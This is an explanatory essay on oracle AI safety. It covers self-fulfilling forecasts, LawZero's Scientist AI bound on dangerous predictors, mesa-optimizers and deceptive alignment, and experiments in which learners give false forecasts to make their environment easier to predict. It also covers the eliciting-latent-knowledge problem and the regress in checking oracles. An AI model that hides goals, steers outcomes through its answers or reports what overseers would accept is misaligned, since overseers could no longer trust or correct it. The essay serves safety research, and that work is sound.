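The obvious rule, that the true probability must lie in C once the oracle has announced C, is too weak. The founder's oracle could announce the set containing only 10% or the set containing only 90%, and either would be correct, so the oracle would still choose between them. It could also satisfy the rule every time by announcing "between 0% and 100%".

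His actual requirement takes account of what readers may do with a set. Somebody who hears "between 25% and 40%" may fix on the worst figure, or the best, or some narrower range. Let f(C′) be the probability that results if people act on a smaller set C′ taken from C. Heitzig requires

C = the set of all values f(C′), for every C′ contained in C

No way of narrowing the answer can then make it false, and the answer includes nothing that some narrowing wouldn't bring about.

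Several sets may satisfy this, but one of them is always contained in all the others. Enlarging C can only add values to the right-hand side, and Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski proved that any such order-preserving operation on sets has a smallest fixed point. This holds even if f has jumps, so the method gives an answer even where no single figure is self-consistent.

The oracle starts with an empty set. Giving an empty answer amounts to refusing to answer, so the first value it adds is the probability that follows a refusal. It then works out what would happen if people acted on that value and adds the result. It continues by doing the same for every subset of the values it has so far. The set can grow quickly, to at most 1, 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 values after the first five steps.

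Heitzig therefore also gives a version that allows only unbroken intervals. It assumes that a higher single figure never lowers the resulting probability, that f has no jumps for single figures, and that people react to a range no more extremely than they would to some figure in it. The smallest interval then runs from the probability after a refusal to the fixed point that the oracle would reach by repeatedly announcing a figure and correcting it. For the bank, the sequence 25%, 32.5%, 36.25%, 38.1% continues towards 40%, so the answer is "between 25% and 40%". This answer is correct if the regulator publishes the range, because the true risk is then between 32.5% and 40%, and also if a newspaper prints only the top figure, because the risk is then 40%.

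Heitzig proposes this as a rule for the scaffold in LawZero's design, where it would replace the criteria about harm. The Predictor would still estimate f, and its trainers would grade it only on accuracy. The only setting in the rule that anybody could adjust to favour an outcome is which kinds of set it allows.

The oracle's answer does depend on how people react to a refusal. Heitzig assumes that the founder's start-up would have a 40% chance of success if the oracle refused to answer. Because 40% is below the threshold at 80%, the smallest set includes 10% but neither of the higher fixed points. If the chance after a refusal had been 85%, the interval would have run from 85% to 90%. A trusted oracle's refusal might itself alarm investors, and anyone who could influence their reaction could influence the answer.

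Heitzig describes an alternative rule that treats all the fixed points alike. It takes the smallest self-consistent set that contains the refusal value and every fixed point. In the start-up example, that set is the whole range from 10% to 90%. He calls the choice between the two rules a real modelling decision and leaves open which is better. Like LawZero's researchers, he also leaves open how a Predictor could learn f for announcements that nobody ever makes.

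### Who ends up choosing

The start-up is a fair test of these methods because the oracle's answer can cause it to succeed or fail. The figures below follow from Heitzig's reaction function. Those for the smallest interval also depend on the assumption that people don't overreact to a range.

| Method | What the founder hears | Chance of success afterwards | What settled the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
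| Best expected squared error | 0% or 100% | 5% or 95% | Nothing in the score, which is tied |
| Repeated retraining | 10% or 90% | The same as announced | The figure at which training began |
| Counterfactual oracle | 40% | 31% | How people behave without an answer |
| Written criteria | 10%, 80% or 90% | The same as announced | Whoever defined harm |
| Smallest interval | 10% to 40% | Between 10% and 31% | How people react to a refusal |
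| Interval with every fixed point | 10% to 90% | About 41% | Mostly the founder's own judgment |

The counterfactual oracle and both kinds of interval take the choice away from the predictor without needing a theory of what is good for the founder, but they still affect what happens to her. Her company would have had a 90% chance of success if she had heard 90%, and a rule that never considers that option has consequences as large as one that rejects it. People who adopt such a rule choose to accept these consequences rather than let anybody weigh them. That may well be wise when the alternative is a powerful system with unknown preferences, but less clearly so when it is a short list of criteria that everyone can read.

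Wider sets leave more of the choice to the reader. The founder who hears "10% to 90%" can decide to believe in her company, and she has a better claim to that decision than the oracle does. But her investors may decide differently, and in Heitzig's example uncertainty pulls the result back towards the 40% that would have followed if the oracle had refused to answer.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest the more modest option of using an oracle that reports fixed points only when there is exactly one and it is desirable. There is exactly one if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1 by some margin, so that changing the announced probability always changes the actual probability by a smaller amount. Someone still has to judge whether the fixed point is desirable, but they can do so before asking the oracle.

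Keeping the answer confidential can also flatten f. If only the regulator and her staff read it, no depositor can panic over it. But the effect depends on how much power the readers have rather than on their number. A finance minister who can close the bank tomorrow may react more strongly to a private forecast of 40% than a million depositors would to a public one.

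## Whether training for prediction alone can produce hidden goals

Every way of choosing among self-fulfilling answers relies on the predictor's estimates of how people will react. If the predictor secretly favoured the bank's failure, it could misstate those reactions, and the scaffold would apply its written criteria to false estimates. LawZero's design tries to prevent such preferences by excluding every training signal that depends on what the answers cause. But training still searches an enormous number of possible networks for one with low prediction error, and it might find one that pursues a goal of its own and predicts accurately because accuracy serves that goal.

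### How one search can produce another

This form of the worry goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. They think most image classifiers aren't optimizers either. But a network could learn to run a search itself, and then there would be two optimizers, the training procedure and the trained network. They call the trained network a "mesa-optimizer", and others call it an inner optimizer.

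Developers choose the objective of the training procedure but not that of an inner optimizer, which is whatever happened to produce good results during training. In the paper's example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for red things earns the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, that agent skilfully navigates to the red objects instead of the doors.

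A bank predictor could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its trainers compare its forecasts with a file that lists which banks failed. One network searches for the probability that the evidence best supports, while another searches for whatever will make its forecast match the file. Forecasts can't change the file during training, so both networks give the same bank a 17% chance of failing. After release, forecasts can affect what goes into the file, so the second network may announce 90% instead and start a run that makes the outcome easier to predict.

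The inner optimizer's goal might also have nothing to do with prediction. In what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the network models the training objective and satisfies it only as a means to another goal. Such a network might predict accurately so that training doesn't change its real goal. Its error on the training data could be as low as that of a network that aims only to predict, so choosing the most accurate network wouldn't remove it. A goal that never improves a prediction uses capacity that could improve others, which creates some pressure in training to eliminate it, but a goal may need very little capacity.

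Evolution shows that one optimizer can produce another with a different objective. It selected for passing on genes, yet it produced people who make their own plans and sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. They acknowledge that very little is known about when training produces inner optimizers, and that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals.

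### From choosing what to compute to choosing what happens

Critics who think many kinds of training lead to agency expect a capable predictor to become goal-directed even if it acquires no goal unrelated to prediction. Training shapes all its internal choices, such as which inputs to examine and when to stop, to serve accuracy. If the predictor later becomes able to persuade its operators to give it more computers, the critics expect it to use that ability to improve its accuracy too.

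In the comments on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one reader objects that the argument assumes someone has put an advanced goal-seeker in a box and told it to predict, whereas in practice developers fit a model to past observations and extend it to future ones. The reply is the general claim that the model that best fits the observations is itself likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions by their consequences.

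Whether the reply works depends on how the predictor makes its internal choices. Suppose it has time for one more step on a question about a bank. Examining the property loans would reduce its expected error by 0.3 bits, and examining the depositors would reduce it by 0.1. If training has only taught it to look at loans first, that habit wouldn't lead it to act on the outside world. But it might contain a general procedure that lists the available options, estimates how much each would reduce the error, and picks the best one. If "persuade the operators to connect more computers" appeared on the list with an estimate of 0.5 bits, the same procedure would pick it.

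Training on a fixed dataset never rewards the predictor for listing that option. Critics would answer that a sufficiently general procedure for listing options would include it anyway. Their argument is more convincing for questions that need a long investigation than for those a person could answer at a glance, but nobody has shown at what point, if any, it begins to hold.

### Learners that can make their own task easier

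Experiments have tested a related possibility, that a learner will change the world to make it easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news site that scores its software on how well it predicts clicks. The software can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away visitors who are hard to predict. The researchers distinguish between an incentive that exists and one the learner will learn to follow. For example, memorizing the answers to a test would always improve a model's score, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data.

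In a simple test, a learner forecasts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always forecasts zero for both has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A learner that always forecasts zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second gives a false forecast in every round, but its expected error is only about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25.

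Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. It adjusts each forecast to reduce the error in the current round, and a forecast of 0.5 only increases that error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. With large populations, the learners often made the false forecast, although the scoring rule was the same. Shorter intervals also made this more likely.

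Such copying can spread a false forecast quickly. Suppose one learner in 1,000 makes the false forecast, and doing so always puts a learner in the top fifth. If each of the top 200 learners is copied once per interval, the number making the false forecast doubles each time until it passes 200 in the eighth interval. By the twelfth, all 1,000 learners make it.

In a second test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

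| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to value only its current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation would mean it was accepting a loss now to improve its future circumstances. A basic learner of this kind defected as intended, but population-based training often produced cooperation.

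Krueger and colleagues identified two possible reasons. First, the outer training process may evaluate learners over a longer period than the learners optimize for. When the researchers replaced population-based training with a process that maximized total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one round. Second, a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so cooperation coincides with good rewards. Even without an outer process, this correlation misled Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

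Making an oracle consider only the current question may not make it safe. The Q-learning program was explicitly set to ignore future rewards, but in most runs its behaviour still increased them.

The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping. They rotated the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner made its environment easier, the next learner there benefited. This reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its original level in both tests, although with ten learners and one-round intervals they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

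It failed in a more realistic simulation of a news site. Showing a visitor an article increased their interest in the topic, and visitors who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the site's predictions accurate sooner but also changed visitors' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only among learners more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

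### Selection on accuracy as a source of agency

The learner in the forecasting test has little more than two adjustable numbers, so it can't contain an inner optimizer. It still gives false forecasts because of the effects those forecasts have. The process that decides which learners to copy does all the searching. A predictor can therefore become an agent in a limited sense, without planning anything, if its developers keep the versions whose answers make the world easier to predict.

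A company that keeps whichever predictor proves most accurate after release is running a slow version of the same process. LawZero's rules forbid selecting predictors this way. Context swapping, which here would mean moving each predictor to a different city every month, might help. But it assumes that the environments are separate, and banks in different cities affect one another.

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) also rules out training on errors that the developers or the system only anticipate. For example, if developers simulated how depositors would react to each forecast and rewarded the forecasts that would come true, the predictor would learn to choose forecasts for their effects, even if none of them reached a real bank during training.

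Training on a fixed dataset avoids both problems, but an inner optimizer could still arise by accident, because a network with a hidden goal may fit the dataset as well as one without. LawZero responds by bounding the probability of such an accident.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues consider a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The posterior determines the probability of H in both cases. For example, if H has a probability of 0.1% when the system never answers and the limit is 1, a Predictor is dangerous if it raises that probability above about 0.27%.

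They then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same training loss. Within each band, they consider what fraction of the Predictors are dangerous before training, when the network's weights are still random. R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band. Their theorem is:

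probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. Before training, the dangerous fraction of any band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. The overall probability of a dangerous network is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either, whichever bands training ends in. The theorem holds at every step of training, so it also covers networks whose training stops early.

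The theorem compares networks within bands of equal loss because training is supposed to make accurate networks far more common than they are at random. If it compared trained networks with all random ones, C_bad would have to include that entire increase. Within a band, C_bad only has to include any tendency of training to favour dangerous networks over others with equal loss.

The figures below are invented, since nobody knows the real values.

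| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1 | About one in a trillion |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1 million | About one in a million |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 10¹² | 91% |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10¹² | About one in 10¹⁸ |

In the third row the theorem is still true but offers almost no reassurance. Whether it is reassuring therefore depends on the arguments that R_shell is tiny and that C_bad isn't enormous. Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the bound since July 2026, but older arguments about inner optimizers are relevant to both claims.

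### Whether danger takes many separate errors

The argument that R_shell is tiny starts from the idea that serious harm needs many errors that fit together. Bengio illustrated this with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, someone who moves at random wins with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The safety paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users severely, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

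Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But nearly all of the rarity in the example comes from treating the errors as independent. Suppose one Predictor in 10,000 has learned a mistaken rule that gradual persuasion is harmless. That one flaw will cause all 10,000 errors, so the dangerous fraction is at least 10⁻⁴. Similarly, a strong Go program finds 100 good moves through one search procedure rather than by luck, and an inner optimizer could coordinate a Predictor's errors in the same way.

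The guardrail has a simple potential flaw of this kind. It compares the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it doesn't. A network that ignores whether the answer is released gives the same figure for both, so the difference is zero and every answer passes. That may do little harm while the network's own answers are uninformative, but if the scaffold used the same comparison to check another company's AI agent, it would let all the agent's actions through. Barely trained networks might often have this flaw, and R_shell takes the worst fraction from any band, including theirs. Developers could deal with this by also blocking actions whose absolute risk is high, or by calculating the bound only for bands accurate enough to release.

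The paper's reply is that a harmful plan needs a particular pattern of false safety judgments, whether these come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary mistakes, and that few of the Predictors in a band will have that pattern. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. But a network with a fixed bias can repeat the same error without memory, and the guardrail's questions may include a history of earlier answers.

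Some harms also don't need a long plan. If one wrong answer about a dangerous pathogen were enough to cause harm, a 1% error rate would make 1% of Predictors dangerous. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases and consider only harms that one mistake is unlikely to cause unless it is very large.

### What random networks can tell us

A randomly initialized network almost certainly can't predict bank failures and has no workable plan to escape oversight. The bands that matter most contain networks that predict very well, and hardly any random networks fall in them. For those bands, R_shell measures what fraction of the networks that predict well by luck are also dangerous. This is the probability that the developer in the critics' thought experiment, who draws weights at random until a network predicts well, ends up with a dangerous one.

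The answer depends on how such lucky networks work. If most of them consist of millions of separate rules, very few will have rules that happen to combine into a harmful plan. If a general search procedure needs fewer precisely set weights than those rules do, many of the lucky networks may contain one. But most of these searches might optimize only for accuracy, so R_shell could still be small.

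But R_shell also depends on how many goals would lead to the same harm. Bengio and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work suggesting that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gain power. If one accurate network in a million has some goal of its own, and nine in ten of those goals would lead it to escape oversight, then R_shell is at least 9 × 10⁻⁷, however many steps the escape takes. It is easier to argue that harmful networks are rare when only a few goals would favour the harm.

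An appendix to the paper tries to make the rarity argument more precise. For a single band, it limits the dangerous fraction after training to

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

Here dΨ measures how rare any one harmful pattern of errors is, and N is the number of such patterns. K₀ accounts for how much random initialization might favour dangerous networks, and K for how much training might favour them. Because d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, which is astronomically large, the authors expect dΨ to outweigh the other terms. With invented values of 100 for dΨ, 20 for log N, 5 for K₀ and 30 for K, the limit is e⁻⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. If K is 80 instead, the limit exceeds 1, so it provides no guarantee.

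Having many questions helps only if errors on the dangerous ones noticeably affect the loss. Suppose safety questions make up 1% of the training weight, and a Predictor lies on one in 1,000 of them, answering 0.1% where the posterior gives 30%. Each lie adds about 2.1 bits of loss on its question, but together they raise the average loss by only about 0.00002 bits per question. Many networks in the same band could differ by that much. According to the appendix, its estimate weakens if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, where a network can change a lot with little effect on its loss. This is partly why the design gives safety questions extra weight in training.

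### Whether training favours the dangerous networks

C_bad would be small if training provided no signal that it was getting closer to a dangerous Predictor. A lock with 40 two-way switches, for example, has about 1.1 trillion settings. Someone who hears a click whenever a switch is in the right position can open it in at most 40 tries, but without the clicks they would need more than 500 billion on average. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, population-based training provided such a signal, because a learner that steered its environment immediately did better. LawZero's consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that signal.

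Choosing among finished networks increases the risk by a limited amount. If a company trains 1,000 networks independently and keeps one, that network is at most 1,000 times as likely to be dangerous as one chosen at random, even if the company keeps a dangerous one whenever there is one. Gradient descent is potentially worse because it makes millions of small adjustments, each building on the last. It could raise C_bad without any signal about harm, provided it favours a useful ability that dangerous networks also tend to have.

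General-purpose search is the obvious candidate. Suppose that in one band, one in a million random networks contains a general search procedure, one in 1,000 of those is dangerous, and networks without such a procedure are never dangerous. The dangerous fraction is then one in a billion. Now suppose that training favours search because the questions are hard, so that half of the trained networks in the band contain it. If one in 1,000 of those is still dangerous, the dangerous fraction rises to one in 2,000. C_bad is then at least 500,000, even though training never rewarded anything harmful.

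Training may favour search, because improving one search procedure can reduce the error on thousands of different questions, while improving a rule of thumb helps with only a few. However, a network has a limited number of steps to produce each answer, which favours shortcuts. LawZero's design may also reduce the need for search inside the Predictor, because the Explainer works through hard questions in written statements. But the Explainer is a trained network too, and may learn to search for explanations that mislead the Predictor.

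Bengio and colleagues reply that any such enrichment must come from accidental links between danger and features that training can detect, such as the size of the gradients. They expect these links to depend on the few features specific to a harm, and not to grow with the enormous number of possible questions. This would follow if danger had little to do with general ability. But if dangerous networks are mostly those that plan well, the link is not accidental and may strengthen as developers train on harder questions.

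They also offer a simpler argument to readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, so if using the exact posterior behind the guardrail is safe, the finished Predictor will eventually be safe too. This argument doesn't rely on C_bad or R_shell, but it only applies in the limit. It doesn't specify how close a real network has to get, and it assumes that malign hypotheses don't make the posterior unsafe.

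### Testing the assumptions

The paper proposes experiments that could prove its assumptions wrong. Researchers would train many networks from different random starting points, group them by loss, and try to provoke dangerous behaviour from the networks in each group. If many networks within a narrow band of loss turned out to be dangerous, R_shell would not be tiny. Researchers could also check whether gradients or other features visible to training predict which networks of equal loss are dangerous. A strong link would suggest that C_bad is large.

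Passing these tests would prove much less. If researchers examine n randomly chosen networks and find none that are dangerous, they can be 95% confident that the dangerous fraction is below about 3/n. Confirming that the fraction is below 2⁻⁴⁰ would take more than three trillion networks, and the test would have to recognize every dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments can refute the claim that R_shell is small but can't certify it, and that the structural arguments for the claim are still informal.

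Researchers could run a smaller experiment with the two-number forecasting game. They would record rounds of the game, train predictors on the fixed record, and then let the predictors' forecasts affect new rounds. An honest predictor would keep forecasting zero for the second number, even after learning that a higher forecast makes the next round easier. Repeating the experiment with larger networks and harder games would show whether false forecasts become more common as the networks learn to plan.

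## What interpretability could guarantee, and whether checking an oracle takes a safe oracle

Experiments on many small networks can show how often training goes wrong, but a regulator with one particular oracle wants to know whether that oracle has a hidden goal. The most direct way to find out is to look inside it. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, is difficult mainly because the networks are so large. A person reading one weight per second without a break would take about 2,200 years to read a network of 70 billion weights, and would still understand very little of how it works.

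Another AI will therefore have to do most of the reading, and somebody has to check that AI too. A commenter raised this objection to *Research Agenda*, the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis's 2025 plan for building a model of the world that people can read. The commenter argued that agents shape so much of the world that any good model of it will include them. Without "a safe benign oracle" to begin with, the commenter said, nobody could guarantee that those agents don't take control of the model, and that guarantee would require solving value alignment after all.

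### The regress and how to stop it

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The oracle is too large for people to understand directly.
2. A guarantee about its internal workings therefore depends on an examiner that can understand it.
3. The guarantee is worth no more than the examiner's reports.
4. An examiner able to understand the oracle is itself too large for people to understand.

The examiner then needs its own examiner, and so on without end. The last step looks weakest, because an examiner might establish one useful fact about an oracle without understanding all of it.

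A small proof checker takes advantage of this. An untrusted AI searches for a proof that the oracle has a certain property, and a program checks every step. The program is short enough for people to read in full, however clever the AI that found the proof. In the comments on his agenda, Ruthenis describes a sealed box that works this way. The AI inside can only submit proofs, and a simple display shows those that pass the check. The AI can withhold a proof, but a false one would fail the check. The method works only if somebody can state the property mathematically. That is easy for "no output exceeds 1", but nobody has managed it for "this network has no goals".

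People can also rely on answers that are easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Similarly, if an untrusted examiner reports that a certain group of features makes the oracle understate the risk of bank failures, people can switch those features off and see whether the forecasts change. This works because the examiner has pointed to a specific fault. If it reports no faults, people have nothing to check, and a dishonest examiner would give the same report.

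Another option is to start with a network small enough for people to understand, use it to examine a slightly more capable one, and continue up to the oracle. This assumes that a network can reliably examine one more capable than itself. The risk of error also grows with each step. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps were, the chance that all ten are right is about 90%. At 95% per step, it is only about 60%. A flaw that all the networks share, perhaps from the same training data, could go undetected at every step.

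LawZero hopes to get its main guarantee from training, without inspecting the network. Its bound on dangerous Predictors depends on how the training procedure behaves, and people can read that procedure's code even if they can't read the network it produces. But the bound also depends on assumptions about how rare dangerous networks are and how little training favours them, and nobody has measured either.

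### What inspection could establish

"We looked inside and it was safe" could mean very different things. The table lists four possible findings about an oracle that has predicted a 17% chance that a bank will fail, roughly in order of how useful they would be.

| Finding | What the regulator learns | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents a certain concept | The oracle distinguishes banks that hide losses from banks that don't | It may ignore the difference or keep it to itself |
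| Its answers match what it represents | 17% is its real estimate | It may have picked 17% from several self-fulfilling figures |
| No goal-directed process selects its answers | The 17% isn't an attempt to bring anything about | The data or the prior may be bad |
| Its behaviour stays within a proven limit | The figure is never wrong by more than a stated amount | The proof may not cover the situation that matters |

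A proven limit on the oracle's error would be the most useful finding because it could make the others unnecessary. If the regulator knew that the oracle's figures were always within one percentage point of the right ones, she would have much less reason to care whether it had goals. But somebody would first have to define what makes a figure right.

Researchers can already produce the weakest finding routinely. Probes have located beliefs, subgoals and user traits in many networks. Tools for this are spreading beyond language models. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents software that applies the same tests to differently built world models, such as those that robots and game-playing programs use. So far the researchers have demonstrated all the tests on only one, an image model called I-JEPA. The software slows a model by about 12% when nobody is using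 it, so developers could leave it attached permanently.

### A planner in the model and a planner in charge

In an oracle that has to predict people, an examiner can't treat every planner as a warning, the way they could in a network that had no reason to plan. In an earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argues that developers can't just penalise a simulator for containing optimizers, because it needs them to model humans and may need a general search procedure to model anything complicated.

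Suppose two networks each give a 40% probability that a bank's treasurer will falsify next month's accounts. Both use the same search procedure to work out which lie would serve him best. The first network turns the result into a forecast. The second runs the procedure again to find which forecast would be most likely to get the regulator to close the bank, and announces the answer, 40%.

A probe trained to detect planning would find the same procedure in both networks, so the examiner also has to establish which options the procedure chooses between and where its result goes.

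One test is to keep the evidence about the treasurer fixed and change what the network represents about its audience, for instance whether anybody will read the answer. The first network should still give 40%, but the second might not. If the prediction could be self-fulfilling, though, even an honest answer depends on who reads it. The examiner can avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the system announced a given figure, as LawZero's design does. An honest answer to that question shouldn't depend on who will read the reply.

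Passing the test on a sample of questions proves little if the second search runs for only one bank in a thousand. Covering every question would require an argument about the network's structure, and the number of harmless planners makes that hard. If an oracle models a million people's plans in a day and an examiner wrongly flags one harmless plan in a thousand, the examiner raises 1,000 false alarms, and one real case would be hidden among them. The examiner could reduce the false alarms by flagging only plans about the oracle's own answers, but then it would have to recognize the oracle's representation of itself, which nobody has labelled.

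The better an oracle's world model is, the harder the oracle is to check. A crude predictor that doesn't model regulators would be easier to verify as safe, but less useful.

### The diamond in the vault

Even without hidden goals, an oracle might not report what it internally represents. The standard account of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center. It describes an AI that guards a diamond. A predictor inside the AI takes a camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will record if the AI carries out those actions. The AI searches through many sequences, and people judge which predicted videos look good.

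Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. In one, a robber takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video shows a diamond, so people approve. But the predictor could forecast that video correctly only by representing the photograph. Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally but does not necessarily report, and here it includes the fact that the diamond is gone.

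The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers train it on simple scenes where people are certain of the answer, and hope it stays honest in complicated ones. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while people describe the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and determines which description fits.

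The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. It never uses the predictor's knowledge of the photograph.

Suppose people label 1,000 training scenes correctly. Both reporters match all 1,000 labels, so the training loss doesn't favour either. But in the scene with the photograph, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people instead mislabel 20 of the training scenes in ways that a model can learn to predict, the simulator reproduces the mistakes and still matches all 1,000 labels. The translator matches only 980, so training favours the wrong reporter, the simulator.

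Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues object that a capable enough planner could deal with those too, and that continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system is an unstable arrangement. In late 2021 they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either make significant progress or clearly understand why the problem was hard. Researchers still treat the problem as open.

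Many proposed solutions have the same weakness as the original training. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of suggestions from outside researchers, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the translator distinguishes a real diamond from a photograph of one, while the simulator answers "yes" to both. But a reporter could also score well by adding random variation to its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight behind each example was, then asking it in use for the answer that an ideal overseer would approve. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern to a quality of oversight that was absent from its training examples.

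The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method that doesn't require translating the predictor's knowledge. The idea is to learn how the prediction "the camera will show a diamond" normally arises inside the network, and to raise an alarm when it arises in some other way. The photograph would trigger the alarm even if nobody could tell what had happened. A legitimate but unfamiliar way of protecting the diamond might trigger it too, so the method needs a way to distinguish dangerous novelty from harmless novelty.

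Evidence from simple cases is encouraging. Mallen and Belrose trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment on networks with a different design. Linear probes trained only on prompts without "Bob" could recover the right answer from a model's internal activity when "Bob" was present. So a model can represent the truth in an accessible form while giving a false answer. But the experimenters knew the right answers and had planted the errors themselves, while an examiner needs a probe that still works on questions whose answers nobody can check.

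### Why correct feedback can't guarantee honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the vault problem into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so although the system may be able to infer it, the developers can't check the inference.

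They first prove that if a system has enough information and is capable enough, its honest answers are the same as the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers can therefore reward honesty, at least where the developers know what is correct.

The trouble starts outside the training data. Suppose that:

- an evaluator scores every answer according to its own best guess
- the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training data
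- it would make mistakes in some other situation
- training doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well on the training data

Then training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of giving its own. For example, a model trained on an engineer's accurate labels to judge whether computer code is correct could learn to recognize either correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. Its judgments would differ between these two cases only when somebody submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

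The theorem rules out certainty that training will work, but doesn't estimate how often it fails. A training method could still favour some equally accurate systems over others, for example by preferring simpler ones or by using interpretability to reward those that report what they represent. The second approach would need a trustworthy way to read the network before training ended. In one respect the real problem is harder than the theorem suggests, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If an oracle used unfamiliar concepts, there might be no exact translation of them.

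Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to systems without goals, and name the Scientist AI as an example. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and LawZero's safety case. LawZero's design differs from their main example because its Predictor learns from consistency with fixed data, not from an evaluator's verdicts. But the paper has a more general result that covers any training objective that two different goals satisfy equally well. The design therefore has to break such ties, and LawZero expects the prior to do this by giving more weight to shorter explanations.

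### Whether the Scientist AI can do without a solution

Bengio accepts that his design doesn't solve the problem of latent knowledge. In his November 2025 talk, he argued that it doesn't need to, because the system can fail only by answering "unknown" too often. It labels a statement true if it assigns a probability close to 1, false if close to 0, and unknown otherwise. He expects its confident answers to be right, given enough data and computation. At worst, it would confirm only what people could have deduced for themselves and answer "unknown" to everything else.

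Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so he rephrases them as claims about probability. "The bank will fail" becomes "the posterior probability that the bank fails is between 15% and 20%", which is definitely true or false. A guardrail can then block any action unless the system is confident that the risk is low. If the system withholds information, the guardrail becomes less useful but stays safe.

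In the vault example, a predictor could do worse than answer "unknown" about the photograph. If it took "true" to mean "what careful people would say", it would confidently report that the diamond was there, since a careful person who trusted the video would say so too. Bengio's argument rules this out only in the limit of ever more data and computation.

When asked which part of the plan might be hard, he named a version of this worry, that the meaning of a hidden variable might drift until "the diamond is in the vault" stood for something else. He has arguments against this but couldn't rule it out. He suggested comparing how the system uses such statements with how an ordinary language model uses them. The comparison requires little of that second AI, since a language model can be a good guide to what people mean by a sentence without being trustworthy about diamonds.

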